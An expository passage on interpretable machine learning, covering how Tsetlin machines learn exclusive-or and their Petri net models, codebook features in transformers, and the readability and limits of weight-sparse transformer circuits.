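The Tsetlin machine goes further than a concept layer, because its learned model consists entirely of logical rules. It was also the first learning method the Newcastle group encoded as a complete Petri net. Granmo built it from automata that the Soviet mathematician Mikhail Tsetlin devised in the 1960s (*The Tsetlin Machine*, 2018).

For exclusive or, each rule, called a clause, can use four conditions: x₁, not x₁, x₂ and not x₂. Each condition has its own automaton with a row of states. The clause excludes the condition when the automaton is in one half of the row and includes it when the automaton is in the other. A reward moves the automaton away from the middle of the row, and a penalty moves it towards the other half. The clause outputs 1 if all its included conditions are true.

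In Granmo's version, half of the clauses then vote for the answer 1 and half against, and the machine answers 1 if the total is zero or more. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the XOR Operator* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler machine with two clauses that both vote in favour. For exclusive or, it should answer 1 if either clause outputs 1. Each automaton has two states, "exclude" and "include", so a single penalty flips it.

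Training presents one case at a time and changes the clauses according to these rules:

| Correct answer | Clause output | Change to the clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Add each missing condition that is true, with probability (s − 1)/s |
| 1 | 0 | Remove each included condition, with probability 1/s |
| 0 | 1 | Add every missing condition that is false |
| 0 | 0 | None |

The parameter s controls how specific the clauses become, and Jiao and colleagues set it to 10. The third rule corrects false alarms, since one false condition makes a clause output 0.

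A clause does not receive this feedback every time. If v is the number of votes, limited to the range from −T to T, the probability of feedback is

(T − v) / 2T when the correct answer is 1

(T + v) / 2T when the correct answer is 0

With T = 1, one vote is enough to stop feedback on a case whose answer is 1, so the other clause can learn a different pattern.

Suppose both clauses start empty, which counts as an output of 1 during training, and the first case is (1, 1), whose correct output is 0. Both clauses wrongly output 1, so feedback is certain, and both add "not x₁" and "not x₂". If the next case is (0, 0), they are wrong again and add "x₁" and "x₂". Each clause is now contradictory and always outputs 0. When (1, 0) or (0, 1) comes up, each clause has a 1/2 chance of receiving feedback, which removes each of its conditions with probability 1/10. One clause may eventually be left with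 "x₁ and not x₂". It can still lose these conditions through feedback on (0, 1) until the other clause has learned "not x₁ and x₂".

Once both clauses are in place, nothing changes. Each case with the answer 1 gets exactly one vote, so the probability of feedback is 0. In the other two cases, both clauses output 0, and the last row of the table applies. *On the Convergence of Tsetlin Machines for the AND and the OR* (2021) explains that a shorter clause such as "x₁" would not last, because it also outputs 1 for (1, 1), and the feedback then pushes it to include "not x₂".

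The eight automata have 2⁸ = 256 combined states. Jiao and colleagues calculated the probability of every step between these states and found only two that the machine can never leave. Both contain the correct pair of clauses, but in opposite orders, and the machine eventually reaches one of them with probability 1. The hidden neurons of the binary exclusive-or network pick out the same two inputs, but a reader has to work through the weights to see this.

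### What a Petri net adds to readable rules

A Petri net of the finished machine would add little to the two clauses, which are shorter and cover every input. Chan and colleagues' 2024 Petri net also models training, because they wanted to show how the automata's starting states influence the machine's decisions and how its calculations drive learning. The finished clauses show neither. For example, a reader can't tell from them which training case added "not x₂".

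In the two-clause machine, the starting states affect how long learning takes and which clause learns which pattern, but not the final answers. The starting states could matter more in a larger machine that stops training early. An ordinary Petri net shows which changes are possible but not how likely they are, so questions about probability still require a calculation like that of Jiao and colleagues. The number of possible combinations of learning states also grows quickly, and would reach about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ if each of the eight automata had 200 states instead of two.

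Petri nets have a clearer advantage in hardware design, where they can show how a circuit runs, which an engineer could not learn from the rules alone. In the circuit by Wheeldon and colleagues, which has no central clock, the diagram shows where one clause must wait for another. Merging certain places in the diagram lets the clauses run in parallel. The time per prediction also depends on what the machine has learned. A clause can output 0 as soon as it finds one false condition, but it must wait for all of them before outputting 1. On iris flower data, more clauses output 1 as training went on, and the average prediction became slower.

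### Discrete codes inside a network

Another approach keeps the neural network but restricts its internal states. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) inserted "codebooks", which are lists of fixed vectors called codes, into trained transformers. Each codebook replaces an activation vector with the sum of the k codes closest to it in direction. They then trained the network further so that it could adapt. Each code is either on or off, so readers no longer have to interpret weak activations.

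Tamkin and colleagues tested this on a task whose true states they knew. A finite-state machine moved at random among 100 numbered states, with ten permitted moves from each. The transformer received only the digits of the state numbers and had to predict the next digit. In a version with k = 1, some codes came to represent particular states. When such a code was on, the machine was in the matching state 97.1% of the time, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. The researchers then replaced the codes for one state with those for another in several layers. The network's predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state, so the codes affected the output as their labels suggested.

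The restriction made this version less accurate. Only 64% of the moves it generated were permitted, compared with 97% for the original network and 10% for random guessing. Raising k to 128 brought the figure back to 96%, but a reader would then have to interpret 128 codes from each codebook. On Wikipedia text, a codebook version of a 410-million-parameter model predicted 46.7% of tokens correctly, almost the same as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. The larger model without codebooks scored 50.5%.

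Discrete codes suit a formal model better than real-valued activations do, since each code could have its own place in a Petri net. But they don't prevent state explosion. The k = 1 network has 20 codebooks with 10,000 codes each, which allows up to 10⁸⁰ combinations for a single token.

### Networks with few connections

A network can also be easier to read if each neuron has only a few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task with every neuron outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense networks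 with the same prediction error on the training data.

One task is to close a quotation with the right mark, single or double. The complete circuit for this task has 12 nodes (individual neurons and channels) and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. A Petri net trace would also include these operations, but it would list them among all the network's other operations and without their meanings.

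A second circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and make the network close a nested list with too few brackets. The full network did make this error, and so did dense networks of similar ability.

A small, readable circuit can still be wrong. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse networks usually have smaller circuits, then tried the circuit search on the nonsense task of continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was over 95% accurate, even though there was no reason for the network to have learned this task.

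Drori also ran the search 100 times on sentences with one male and one female name, where the right pronoun always matched the first name. Many of the resulting circuits failed almost completely when both names had the same gender, although the full network was right 81% of the time. These circuits probably used the second name and chose the opposite pronoun. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training itself. The proofs by Hadad and colleagues address the same weakness, at least for inputs close to those tested.

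Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided choosing a task in advance. They set single weights to zero, found where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for those places. One weight, for example, mattered at the words "import" and "from". They counted a rule only if it also worked on ten new samples of text:

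| Network | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70M) | 0.4% |

Sparse training helps, but at least 85% of the nonzero weights still have no reliable rule. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes. They can refer only to nearby tokens, so they may be unable to express what some of the unexplained weights mean.

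Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense networks of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues expect that sparse networks will never match the most capable models. In a later post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls this a "terrible cost" and lists having to train a special model as a downside of the method. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, reports that it is still difficult to keep these networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The extra computing power is also harder to justify if, as Arora and colleagues found, ordinary networks already have fairly sparse circuits of neurons.

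Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse network alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations. Changing the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense network much more likely to produce the other mark. This method could let researchers study a narrow behaviour of a capable model without rebuilding the model, but so far they have tried it on only two simple tasks and a four-layer network.

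### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

Even in a small decision tree, the path to a decision can be a misleading explanation of it. Suppose a bank's tree first tests whether an applicant's income is high. On both branches, it then tests whether the applicant's debts are low and approves the applicant if they are. Otherwise, it rejects applicants with low income and checks whether those with high income have a permanent job. The path for an applicant with high income and low debts includes both facts, but low debts alone guarantee approval.

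A program can quickly remove such unnecessary conditions. Bassan and colleagues note that the smallest sufficient reason is hard to find even for trees. With only a few features, however, a program can try every combination.

Even simpler questions can be hard to answer when a model's rules vote. In Granmo's machine, two clauses that vote against the answer 1 can represent the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)": "not A and not B" and "A and not C". If no clause votes in favour, the machine answers 1 exactly when neither of these applies, which is when the formula is true. The same translation works for any formula of this form, however long, so deciding whether a Tsetlin machine can ever answer 1 is NP-complete, even though every clause is easy to read.

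Size is a more immediate problem for a reader. Rudin cites the psychological finding that people can keep about seven things in mind at once, give or take two. According to Wheeldon, Shafik and colleagues, in *Learning Automata based Energy-efficient AI Hardware Design for IoT Applications*, a Tsetlin machine has

2 × inputs × clauses per class × classes

automata. With 784 black-and-white pixels, ten digits and 1,000 clauses per digit, that makes 15.7 million automata and 10,000 clauses. Granmo shows that a person can view a single clause as a small picture, in which some pixels must be black, some must be white and the rest don't matter. But the machine's answer depends on how many clauses vote each way, and a person can't follow thousands of votes by looking at one picture at a time.
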